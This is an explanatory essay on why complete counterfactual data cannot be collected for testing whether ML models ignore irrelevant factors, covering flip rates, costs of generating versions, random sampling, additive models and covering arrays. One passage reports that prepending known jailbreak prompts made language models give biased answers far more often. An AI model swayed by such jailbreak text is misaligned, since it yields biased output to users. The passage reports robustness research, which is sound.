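# Why full counterfactual data collection is impractical for invariance testing, and what approximations can replace it

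## What an invariance test compares

An invariance test checks whether a machine-learning model gives the same output when something irrelevant to its task changes, such as the background behind an object, the name in a document or the make of scanner that produced an X-ray. Testers do this because a model can score well on ordinary examples while relying on something it should ignore, then fail when that thing changes. A complete test would run the model on every irrelevant variation of every input. Nobody can collect all of those variations for most real data, so testers use substitutes, and they disagree about which ones to trust.

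The standard example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on such photographs can classify nearly all of them correctly by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Including a few cows on sand in the training data may not prevent this. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) explains that the network can apply the colour rule to the majority and memorise each exception, so even a perfect score on the training data does not rule out the shortcut.

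Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a commercial classifier on real photographs of cows in different places. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a network might label a lush, hilly landscape with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

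To find out whether a classifier uses the background, we would ideally test it on the same cow, in the same pose and light, once on grass and once on sand. The pasture and beach photographs are suggestive, but separate photographs can also differ in the animal, its pose, its distance and the light, and any of these might have caused the classifier's error.

The background here is a *nuisance factor*, a feature of the input that the tester says should not affect the output. A *version* is an input with a particular setting of its nuisance factors. Two versions of the same case that differ only in a nuisance factor form a *counterfactual pair*. It is called counterfactual because at least one of the two versions usually never happened. The cow stood on grass, for example, so a picture of it on sand at that moment shows something that did not happen.

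An *environment* is a setting that data come from, such as a place, a hospital or a deployment, with its own mix of nuisance factors. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, pasture appears in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% from another. Data from different environments are much easier to collect than counterfactual pairs, but comparing environments gives weaker evidence. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those cameras and 41% of pictures from nine cameras it had never seen. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so the surroundings are a likely cause of the gap. But the individual animals and their distance from the camera also differed, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the surroundings.

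### The definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the requirement a formal statement. Let X be the input and Z the nuisance factor. X(z) is the input that would have existed had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. If X is a photograph of a particular cow, X(grass) and X(sand) are two of its versions. Call the model f. It is *counterfactually invariant* to Z when it gives the same output on every version of a case:

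f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

with exceptions of total probability zero at most.

Invariance must hold in every individual case, and averages can completely hide a failure. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a small example in which each case has a hidden fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. In one setting of the factor, the output matches the flip, and in the other it is the opposite. Half the outputs are 1 in either setting, so the overall results look identical even though changing the factor changes the output in every case.

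Young and Matthews (2026) found something close to this in *EQUITRIAGE*. They had five language models assign emergency patients an urgency level from 1 to 5, then repeated the test with each patient's gender and first name swapped. One model, Nemotron-3-Super, changed the level in 43.8% of 9,346 pairs, but the shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points. Part of this contrast arises because the first measure counts any change of level, while the second changes only when patients move across the line between levels 2 and 3. The changes also ran in both directions in nearly equal numbers, so they largely cancelled out.

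The definition of invariance does not require accuracy, so an invariance score means little without an accuracy score. A model that outputs "cow" for every picture is perfectly invariant. When Veitch and colleagues penalised one of their models too heavily for depending on the nuisance factor, it gave the same answer for all inputs and had zero accuracy on the group of examples where it performed worst.

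### The table of versions

The ideal data for an invariance test form a table with one row per case and one column per setting of the nuisance factors. The invented example below has four images and three backgrounds. Each cell holds the probability a classifier assigns to "cow", and the classifier predicts "cow" above 0.5 and "camel" below. Bold marks the version a photographer actually took.

| Image | Grass | Sand | Snow |
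|---|---|---|---|
| Cow 1 | **0.98** | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Cow 2 | **0.99** | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Camel 1 | 0.54 | **0.44** | 0.46 |
| Camel 2 | 0.12 | **0.02** | 0.04 |

A counterfactually invariant classifier would have the same number in every cell of a row. This one does not, but nobody could tell from ordinary data. The photographer found cow 1 on grass, and no photographs exist of that moment in the other two settings. Real data fill about one cell per row, here four of twelve, and no row has the two cells that a comparison needs. With more settings or factors, the filled share of the table shrinks. The classifier is also right on all four photographs, so it would score 100% on an ordinary accuracy test.

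Statisticians have long worked with a table of this kind. In medicine, the rows are patients, the columns are treatments and the cells are outcomes. Donald Rubin called it the Science Table, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), and with two treatments an observer sees only half of it. Each unit reveals at most one of its possible outcomes, which is known as "the fundamental problem of causal inference". The review *Causal Inference* (2017) therefore treats the whole field as a missing-data problem.

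Missing outcomes are easier to obtain in invariance testing than in medical statistics. A patient who took the drug cannot go back and not take it, so the outcome without the drug can never be observed. A model can be run on any input at any time, so the tester lacks only the input. If someone can produce a believable X(sand) for cow 1, running the model once more gives the missing output.

The table can be complete when the tester invents the nuisance factor. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues randomly gave each of a set of Amazon clothing reviews one of two forms of common words. In one form, "the" became "thexxxxx". Every review then has exactly two versions, and both are available. These pairs are indisputable, but the altered spelling is not a practical concern for users of a review classifier.

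### Flip rate, average sensitivity and worst case

There are several ways to reduce the whole table to a single number. The three backgrounds form three counterfactual pairs in each row, twelve in total. The next table gives the absolute difference between the two probabilities in each pair, and the last column counts the pairs on which the decision changes.

| Image | Grass and sand | Grass and snow | Sand and snow | Changed decisions |
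|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Cow 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Camel 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Camel 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

The *flip rate* is the share of counterfactual pairs on which the model's decision changes. Here it is 4 out of 12, or 33%. Young and Matthews used this measure for the triage models.

*Average sensitivity* is the mean difference in the model's score across pairs. The twelve differences add up to 2.40, so the average sensitivity is 0.20. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses a measure of this type on classifiers that detect toxic comments. Its baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely, a gap of 0.96. The paper averages such gaps over all the substitutions for each comment, then over comments.

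*Worst-case sensitivity* is the largest difference in any pair. In the table it is 0.60, for cow 1 between grass and sand. The formal definition of fairness that Garg and colleagues adopted requires the difference to stay within a tolerance ε for every input and each of its counterfactuals, so worst-case sensitivity is the smallest ε that a model satisfies. When ε is zero, the definition is the same as that of Veitch and colleagues.

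The measures can disagree about the same row. Cow 2's probability drops by 0.40 between grass and sand, but its prediction never flips because the probability started so high. Camel 1 is near the threshold, so its prediction flips twice on differences of 0.10 or less. The flip rate is probably the right measure if only the final decision has consequences, but it is a coarse test of whether the background affects the computation at all.

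The three measures also differ in how well they can be estimated when cells are missing. A random sample of pairs gives a fair estimate of the flip rate or the average, but not of the worst case, since the worst pair may be untested. A sample that is not random can mislead on all three. If the tester could obtain only the grass and snow versions, the flip rate would be 25%, the average about 0.12 and the worst case 0.20, a third of its true value. With only grass and sand, the flip rate would be 50%, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a list of the settings tested.

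### Which changes are admissible

This arithmetic assumes that the output *should* stay the same along a row. Before the test begins, someone has to choose which changes are admissible, meaning changes that should not affect the right answer. Veitch and colleagues leave this choice to the analyst and the application, but it can be awkward. In one of their examples, a website wants to predict how helpful readers will find a product review, and the analyst declares the reviewer's sentiment a nuisance factor. But enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore that detail, even if it would be useful in every setting. Similarly, in the cow example, an ecologist who has only a blurred photograph and cannot take another might well want the classifier to use the habitat.

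Lopez-Paz argues that no general rule is available to settle such cases. He starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. The definition is incomplete without a list of those transformations, and Nozick held that scientists cannot know the list in advance but revise it together with their facts, each in light of the other. For example, classical physicists took the length of a rigid body to be the same for every observer, until relativity widened the set of admissible changes of viewpoint and length turned out to vary.

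Lopez-Paz also cites Federica Russo, who wrote that invariance tests in the social sciences have no "golden recipe" for choosing the environments, because working out the relevant population and its subgroups is itself a major part of the research. It does not help much to specify what is relevant, such as the shape of the animal, and let everything else vary, because this is the same choice in another form. The physicist Eugene Wigner also conceded that "relevant" was ill-defined.

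This argument draws on the history of science and philosophy, and it doesn't prove that no recipe could exist for some narrow task. Few people would dispute, for instance, that a cow on sand is a cow. Lopez-Paz takes a more modest lesson from James Woodward that seems hard to reject, which is that a claim of invariance is incomplete until it states the changes it covers. For example, "invariant to background" should read "invariant to a change among grass, sand and snow".

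Admissibility can also vary from case to case within one factor. Young and Matthews swapped gender in almost all of their patient descriptions but left 22 unpaired, such as those with prostate or pregnancy-related complaints, because the swapped patient would make no clinical sense. In other cases the swap makes sense, but the answer should change. For example, *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women. Wang, Phan and colleagues separate questions like this, which have factual answers, from questions that depend on values, such as whether the same insult does more harm to one group than to another. For questions that depend on values, they want the tester to state the value the test relies on. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 were based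 on the idea that a model should treat groups alike.

Medicine offers a case with no dispute about values. Doctors should reduce the dose of immediate-release tramadol, a painkiller, for older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres per minute. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) tested 28 language models on paired questions built around rules like this. Mean accuracy was 63.6% on questions about a fixed patient and 45.1% on the paired ones, and on average the models got both questions in a pair right only 20% of the time. One medical model was given a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52, to whom the tramadol rule does not apply. It identified the correct option in its reasoning but still recommended reducing the dose.

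*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses the flip rate on pairs that consist of a harmful example and a minimally edited harmless one. The ideal flip rate on these pairs is 1, and a rate of zero is a failure, because a model that never changes its answer must be wrong about one member of every pair. The paper also reports the share of pairs on which both answers are correct, since a model can change its answer and be wrong both times.

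## Why the full set of counterfactuals cannot be collected

After deciding which changes are admissible, a tester has to fill in the table of versions. With most real data, nobody can finish the table because there are too many versions, each one costs money to make and check, and many would show something that never happened. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

### The number of versions

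Suppose a photograph has k nuisance factors, such as background, lighting and camera angle, and each factor can take v values. If the factors can be combined freely, the photograph has vᵏ versions. With five values per factor, two factors give 25 versions and ten give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

If ten factors can each take five values, a single photograph has about 9.8 million possible versions. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a dataset for studying how classifiers use backgrounds. It has 4,050 test images, 450 for each of nine classes such as dogs, birds and vehicles. A complete table for those images would need about 39.6 billion versions.

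Five values per factor is a conservative assumption. *Deep Nets* (2018) considers a graphics program that draws one object and has 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. If each setting has 1,000 values, the program can draw 10³⁹ different images, while a person sees roughly 10⁹ images in a year. According to the paper, some tasks may avoid this explosion. Medical images, for example, vary comparatively little in context, since the pancreas is always close to the duodenum.

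Varying even one factor can require too many images. Placing each of the 4,050 test objects in ImageNet-9 on each of the 4,050 backgrounds would give 16.4 million images. Testers usually use far fewer. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) uses eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, with 6,400 composite images in each set. The backgrounds are the eight most common in the source photographs: sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds. Sand is not among them, so a test limited to these backgrounds could miss a classifier that uses sand as evidence of a camel.

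A longer list would help, but no finite list can include every real background. "Grass" covers an alpine pasture, a mown lawn and a football pitch at dusk, and each looks different from one hour to the next. The 4,050 backgrounds in ImageNet-9 are the ones that happened to be behind the objects in that collection. So in the formula, v depends on how coarsely the tester divided each factor, and k is the number of factors the tester thought of.

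*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes a related point about sampling. If the target population holds 10²⁰ images, a sample of a billion contains one in every 100 billion. Covering such a small share hardly affects the precision of an estimated average, such as the flip rate, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. But nobody can draw a random sample of all backgrounds without some way of listing them.

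To test a case with n versions, the tester needs to run the model only once on each version and compare each output with one reference, usually the output on the original. If every output equals the reference, they all equal each other. The number of pairs therefore adds nothing to the work of collection, even though there are n(n − 1)/2 of them, or about 47.7 trillion when n is 9,765,625.

The other measures also follow from the n outputs. If the model outputs "cow" for a versions and "camel" for b versions, the decision changes on a × b pairs. In the invented table, the model labels Cow 1 "cow" on two backgrounds and "camel" on one, which gives the two changed pairs counted there. The worst-case sensitivity is the highest score in the row minus the lowest.

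The full set of counterfactuals can be collected when there are few enough combinations of factors. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes a robot arm that held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. The researchers photographed every combination of six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints, which made 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 real photographs. For a classifier that names the shape, the other six factors are nuisances, and each shape appears in 172,800 versions.

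The researchers managed this by excluding almost all other variation. They closed off the platform with black sheets and lit it evenly with three lamps. Varying the lighting across five levels as well would have required about 5.2 million photographs, still of plain objects on a plain background.

### The price of making and checking versions

People can write new versions of a document by hand. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes the work involved. Workers hired on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rewrote film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. Other jobs involved revising pairs of sentences for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. These edits were meant to change the right answer, so they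 do not test invariance. But the labour is much the same, because edits for an invariance test also have to change one thing in a real document and leave the rest alone.

Each revised review took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. The study involved 713 workers, and payments totaled $10,778.14. For the film reviews, the researchers left out the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable, sampled 2,500 of the rest and gave each to two workers. They then spent four weeks inspecting every revision and rejected about 2%. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision, which left 2,440 reviews in two versions each.

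At the same rate, producing all 9,765,625 versions of one document would cost about $6.3 million and take 814,000 hours of editing, a year's full-time work for about 400 people. Inspecting the results at the researchers' pace of about 5,000 revisions in four weeks would take roughly another 150 years. These figures are probably too low, because setting ten factors at once will take an editor longer than changing one.

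Image models have made new versions of a picture much cheaper to produce. In late 2026, Google charges $0.0336 for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image from Gemini Nano Banana 2.1, which can edit existing pictures, plus a small charge for the input. Batch jobs cost half as much per image. Both companies bill by the token, and OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* has the same price of $30 per million output tokens, although the number of tokens per image may differ.

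The table below applies these prices to one case with ten factors that each take five values, and then to 4,050 such cases. The prices for human work date from 2019 and are for text, so the comparison with images is rough.

| Task | Price per version | One case | 4,050 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human revision | $0.65 | $6.3 million | $25.7 billion |
| Generated image, in batches | $0.0168 | $164,000 | $664 million |
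| One human check | $0.15 | $1.5 million | $5.9 billion |

The single-factor test places every ImageNet-9 object on every background. Generating these images would cost about $276,000, which a large laboratory could afford, and pasting the objects in with ordinary software would cost far less. The ten-factor test would be too expensive even for a large laboratory.

Generating the images also takes time. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) timed several methods on one A100, a processor widely used for AI. Their method made about 64 images a second on a toy dataset of small squares on plain backgrounds, and about 12 a second on photographs of faces. Some older methods took 50 seconds or more per image. The 39.6 billion images would take about 19.5 years at 64 a second and 104 years at 12 a second.

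Renting a thousand processors would cut the 19.5 years to about a week, so the time needed depends largely on how much a tester can spend. The fast method also produced lower-quality counterfactuals. On the faces, one of the slow methods changed the decisions of both the classifier and a second classifier trained to imitate it in 92% of attempts, compared with 42% for the fast method.

Someone then has to check that each new version changed what it should and nothing else. For the sentence pairs, Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.15 per check and had three workers check each pair. They discarded about 9% of this data. One check at that price costs about nine times as much as generating an image in batches, and three cost 27 times as much, so when generation is this cheap, most of the money goes to checking.

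Checking counterfactual medical images requires experts, who are scarce. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) used a model to paint healthy tissue over marked regions of breast X-rays. Each expert in the main review looked at 40 generated images, and each image got two or three readings. At that rate, getting two readings of every version of a single case with ten factors, each taking five values, would take about 488,000 experts.

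Software can do some of this work. Google charges $0.0006 per input image for batch use of its Gemini 3 Pro Image model, so reading both the original and the new version costs $0.0012, not counting the charge for the model's written verdict. People must still check at least a sample to find out how often the software is wrong.

Bender and Morik also reduce the labour by having a person judge a whole group of similar edits at once. With 10 kinds of edit, 5 classifiers and 1,000 images for each combination, this reduces the number of judgements from 50,000 to 10. But it relies on every image in a group showing the same change, which is part of what the person is supposed to check.

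### Versions that nobody can record

Counterfactual data cannot be recorded at any budget because they describe events that did not happen. A hospital that X-rayed a patient on Tuesday morning cannot go back and record the same moment on a different scanner, or the same patient with a different sex. Because ordinary data lack this second version to compare against, Veitch and colleagues call a direct check of counterfactual invariance impossible and look for statistical patterns in those data instead.

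With text, even specifying the missing counterfactual can be hard. Suppose the nuisance factor is a reviewer's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" produces a negative review, but an unhappy customer might have mentioned other details or written half as much.

Kaushik and colleagues measured how much two workers' edits to the same film review overlapped. They counted the places both workers had changed as a share of the places at least one had changed, and the average was 25.5%. The overlap fell from 41.6% in reviews of up to 50 tokens (roughly, words) to 16.2% in the longest ones. Both revisions may be good, but nobody can tell which is closer to what the original reviewer would have written.

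For some factors, however, a tester can record a real counterfactual pair, or something very close to one, if the case stays the same while the tester changes the factor. The robot arm could return a cube to the same position in front of a different background. Tissue on a glass slide also stays the same, so several devices can scan it. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners each, aligned the scans and cut out ten regions per slide, which gave them 480 samples in five versions, or 2,400 images. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) covers 323 specimens scanned on six devices, with a second magnification on one of them, for 2,261 slide images.

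Pairs like these can reveal effects that unpaired data hide. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the images from all five scanners together, the groups overlapped heavily because differences between pieces of tissue obscured the differences between scanners. When they instead plotted how far each image departed from one reference scanner's image of the same tissue, the five groups separated easily in the features that a standard neural network extracted.

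Living people are harder, because they move and change between scans. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes 20 healthy volunteers who were each scanned on six MRI scanners at five sites in Oxford and Nottingham. Nine of them also had five repeat scans on a single scanner, to measure how much scans differ when the scanner stays the same. The study took more than 160 sessions and produced six approximate versions of each person. Walking the cow from the pasture to the beach would also produce only an approximate version, because its pose and the light would change on the way.

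Repeated CT scans would expose a living person to extra radiation. *CT Cadaveric dataset for Radiomics features stability assessment in lumbar vertebrae* avoids this by using the trunk of a donated body. Researchers scanned it on three machines, varying the voltage at one fixed current and the current at one fixed voltage. They also repeated the scan on one machine an hour later, after repositioning the body. A cadaver doesn't breathe or age between scans, but all of these scans provide counterfactuals for only one subject.

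Nobody can reset a patient's sex in this way, so a tester who wants real images has to compare different patients. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, did this with PadChest, a collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, most of which they used for training. They matched groups of patients by age band and by whether they had pneumonia. In one comparison, where the groups differed in both sex and scanner make, the matched test group shrank to 910 images, 65 of them with pneumonia. They warn that a large enough matched group may not exist for rare conditions, new scanners or single clinics. Even a perfectly matched group consists of other people, which is one reason they also used a generative model to alter each patient's own image.

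Some counterfactual versions can be collected under one definition of the factor but not under another. In the triage test by Young and Matthews, the factor could be the name and gender words in the patient's notes, and replacing those words gives exactly the version required. If the factor is the patient's actual gender, a nurse might have asked a patient of a different gender different questions and written different notes, which nobody has. The first definition makes the test much easier to run, but the test then measures only the effect of the words.

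### What cheaper generation changes

Falling prices have already made image generation affordable for small tests. Google charges $0.067 per image for the model that Nano Banana 2.1 updates, twice what it charges for Nano Banana 2.1. Giving each of the 4,050 ImageNet-9 test images five new backgrounds would require 20,250 images and cost about $340 at the current batch price. Checking each new image once at the 2019 rate would cost about $3,000.

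Lower prices help much less with the number of versions. The price per image would have to halve about 16 times to cut the cost of the 39.6 billion images from $664 million to the $10,778 that Kaushik and colleagues spent. Each additional five-valued factor multiplies the number of images by five, so seven more would multiply it by 78,125 and cancel all 16 halvings.

A larger budget would not make most counterfactuals observable. A generator can produce a patient's X-ray as another scanner might have recorded it, but there is usually no real scan to compare it with. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) identifies this lack of ground truth as the difficulty in judging generated brain scans. The exceptions are factors that a tester can reset, such as the scanner. With the slides from Ryu and colleagues, for instance, a tester could generate the second scanner's image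 and compare it with the real one. A tester cannot reset a patient's sex, so there is no real image to compare with the generated one.

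## The case for testing a chosen part of the combinations

A photograph with ten nuisance factors of five values each has 9,765,625 versions, but a tester may not need most of them. A random sample can show how often the model's decision changes. If the factors affect the model in a simple way, a tester can work out its output on all the versions from a few dozen. A tester can also write a short list of versions that includes every combination of values for any two or three factors, or start with the versions that seem most likely to matter. These methods all require far fewer tests, but they support different conclusions.

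### Random sampling

To estimate the flip rate, the tester picks a photograph at random, picks two of its versions at random and runs the model on both. A changed decision counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, and the average over many draws estimates the flip rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how wrong this estimate can be. After n independent draws, the probability that the average misses the true rate by ε or more is at most

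2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²). For an error of two percentage points, ε is 0.02 and n is 3.689 / 0.0008, which rounds up to 4,612 draws.

The number of combinations does not appear in the formula, so 4,612 draws are enough for ten factors or for a hundred. Reducing the error to one point requires 18,445 draws. Each draw uses two versions, so 4,612 draws require 9,224 images. At the prices in the previous section, generating them in batches would cost about $155, and having a person check each one once would cost about $1,400. The same formula works for average sensitivity, because the difference between two probabilities also lies between 0 and 1.

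If the true flip rate is p, the probability that none of n draws shows a changed decision is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 4,612 draws without a change, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 0.065%.

Even with a rate that low, the model can still have a serious failure. Suppose it fails on one combination that has a probability of one in a million. By the same arithmetic, the tester needs about 3 million versions, or 1.5 million draws, for a 95% chance of seeing that combination at least once. The 9,224 versions in the smaller sample give a chance of about 0.9%. This may not matter for an app that sorts holiday photographs, but a fleet of driverless cars would meet such a combination regularly.

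The estimate also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If the five backgrounds have equal weight, sand counts as much as grass, although few cows stand on sand. The tester can use realistic weights, but then the sample will contain very few cows on sand, which is where the shortcut fails.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of sampling to language models in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They started with pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's gender or race, and added the same randomly drawn text to the front of both. For a model that reads 2,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, far too many to list. For each pair, they drew 50 texts, used software to judge whether the two answers showed bias, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

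On 250 gender pairs about occupations, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time with no added text. When the added text came from a mixture of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), the average interval for that rate was 80% to 96%. For Mistral-7B, a smaller model, the rate was 100% without added text, and the interval was 22% to 42% with the jailbreak text. These are older models, but the results show how much a sampled rate depends on what the tester samples from.

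Fifty draws are also too few to rule out bias in as many as 7% of cases, because the interval runs from 93% to 100% even if all 50 are unbiased. And the interval describes the software's verdicts, which matched human judgements of the occupation answers only 76% of the time. More draws would narrow the interval without correcting those verdicts. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, used a similar method to bound the probability of a correct answer, and found weaknesses that came from ordinary noise in prompts.

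### When a few versions determine the rest

Random sampling requires no assumptions about how the factors affect the model. A tester who is willing to make some can learn much more from each version.

Suppose changing a factor to a given value shifts the model's score by a fixed amount, whatever the values of the other factors. The tester runs the model on one reference version and on every version that differs from it in one factor. With ten factors and four alternative values for each, that takes 41 runs. The score of any other version is the reference score plus the relevant shifts, so these 41 scores determine the scores of all 9,765,625 versions. The tester can also calculate the worst case, the largest score difference between any two versions, exactly. It is the sum of the gaps between the highest and lowest shift for each factor, counting the reference value as a shift of zero.

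Probabilities cannot keep adding up this way because they stop at 0 and 1. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), work better because they have no upper or lower limit. They equal 0 when the probability is 0.5.

If pairs of factors also interact, each of the 45 pairs adds 4 × 4 = 16 unknown quantities, or 720 in total, and 761 suitably chosen versions determine the table. Allowing interactions among three factors raises the number of versions to 8,441. The 4,050 test images in ImageNet-9 would require 166,050 versions under the additive assumption and about 3.1 million under the pairwise one, compared with 39.6 billion for the complete tables.

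In the invented table of cows and camels, a similar assumption across images works for the camels but fails for the cows. Camel 1's probability of "cow" is 0.10 higher on grass than on sand and 0.02 higher on snow than on sand. Adding those differences to the 0.02 that camel 2 scored in its real photograph, on sand, correctly gives 0.12 on grass and 0.04 on snow. Cow 1's score is 0.60 lower on sand than on grass, so the same method predicts that cow 2's score will fall from 0.99 to 0.39, changing the decision to "camel". Cow 2's actual score on sand is 0.59, so the decision remains "cow".

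A tester can check the assumption by predicting the scores of a few hundred randomly chosen versions and then running the model on them. Large errors show that the assumption is wrong. Small errors suggest that it holds for typical versions, but a random sample can miss a rare exception.

The argument is stronger for linear models, which compute their score as a weighted sum of the input's features, θ·x. If two versions differ by a vector δ, their scores differ by θ·δ, so the model is invariant to that change only when θ·δ = 0. Suppose every nuisance change is a linear combination of k independent directions, and the tester has k pairs whose differences span those directions. If θ·δ is zero for all k pairs, it is zero for every linear combination of their differences, so the model is invariant to every nuisance change in every photograph. If ten factors with five values each always shift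 the features by the same vectors, there are at most 40 directions, so 40 pairs would be enough for the whole dataset.

*From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train models. Its method, noisy counterfactual matching, looks for the most accurate classifier among those that give the same output for both members of each pair in a small set. For a type of linear classifier, the paper proves that the error in a new environment is at most the training error plus a term for the nuisance directions that the pairs missed. The extra term disappears when there are as many perfect, independent pairs as nuisance directions. The proof assumes that environments differ only in features that have no causal influence on the label.

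Real pairs also differ in accidental ways, and a classifier that had to ignore every difference would lose useful information. The method therefore makes the classifier ignore only the strongest directions among the differences. Choosing too few leaves some of the shortcut in place, while too many reduce accuracy in the training environment.

In a simulation with 20 nuisance directions, 20 perfect pairs were enough to match a classifier trained directly on the new environment, though larger errors in the pairs reduced its accuracy. Bai and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on bird pictures, using features from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In these pictures, the background usually matches the type of bird. With 240 pairs, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 81.2%, compared with 78.1% for ordinary training. Randomly matched pairs were much worse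 than no pairs, with an accuracy of 26.9%.

The theory covers a linear classifier on fixed features. It gives less reason to trust a few pairs as a test of a whole neural network, because replacing grass with sand may shift the network's features in a different direction for each photograph.

### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2, for example, the list contains every pairing of a background with a camera angle, of a background with a type of light, and so on. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, use a small array of zeros and ones that can be written like this for three factors with two values each:

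| Test | Background | Light | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | Sun | Side |
| 2 | Grass | Cloud | Front |
| 3 | Sand | Sun | Front |
| 4 | Sand | Cloud | Side |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, so four tests cover every pair that all eight would. The array omits half of the three-way combinations, such as a front view on sand under cloud, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three of those values.

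Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of values, so the tests must cover 1,125 value pairs. One test covers 45 of them, so an array needs at least 25 tests. The exact minimum is often unknown, according to an introduction to the subject by NIST, the US standards agency. The next table gives the range of possible sizes for the smallest array in this case, according to Colbourn and colleagues' tables from 2010. An array of the larger size is known to exist.

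| Factors covered together (t) | Combinations to cover | Tests in the smallest array |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 29 to 36 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 145 to 185 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 725 to 1,245 |
| 5 | 787,500 | 3,625 to 8,169 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 16,875 to 44,368 |

A tester therefore needs at most 36 versions to cover every pair. A random sample of 36 would miss about 259 of the 1,125 pairs on average, and the tester would need about 250 random versions for a 95% chance of covering every pair. Generating 36 versions of each of the 4,050 ImageNet-9 images would produce 145,800 images and cost about $2,450 in batches.

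The same counting can compare a test set with the data that a model will receive in use. *Set-difference coverage* is the fraction of value pairs in the deployment data that do not occur in the test set. If the deployment data contain 900 value pairs and the test set lacks 90 of them, the set-difference coverage is 10%. The measure can reveal untested combinations before anyone runs the model, but it requires labels for every factor in both datasets, and it does not show whether the model fails on the missing pairs.

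The argument for stopping at pairs or triples comes from ordinary software. Engineers who studied failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database found that one or two factors triggered most failures and none needed more than six. If neural networks behaved the same way, a six-way array would catch every failure in the running example with at most 44,368 tests, or 0.45% of the table.

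Neural networks may not behave the same way. A program often has explicit branches, such as a few lines that run only with one browser and one printer, so a bug in those lines appears only when both values are present. A neural network adds up many small influences, and its decision may change only when many of them favor the same change.

For example, suppose a classifier's log-odds for "cow" start at 2.5, and each of the ten factors has one unfavourable value that subtracts 0.3. With eight unfavourable values the log-odds are 0.1 and the answer is still "cow", but with nine they are −0.2 and the answer changes. Only about one version in 240,000 has nine or more unfavourable values, so a 36-test array would almost certainly contain none.

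The factors in this example do not interact in the score, so the scores from the additive method's 41 versions would expose the problem. They would show ten separate drops of 0.3, which add up to 3.0, more than enough to change the decision. Recording the model's scores as well as its decisions is therefore worthwhile, whichever versions the tester chooses.

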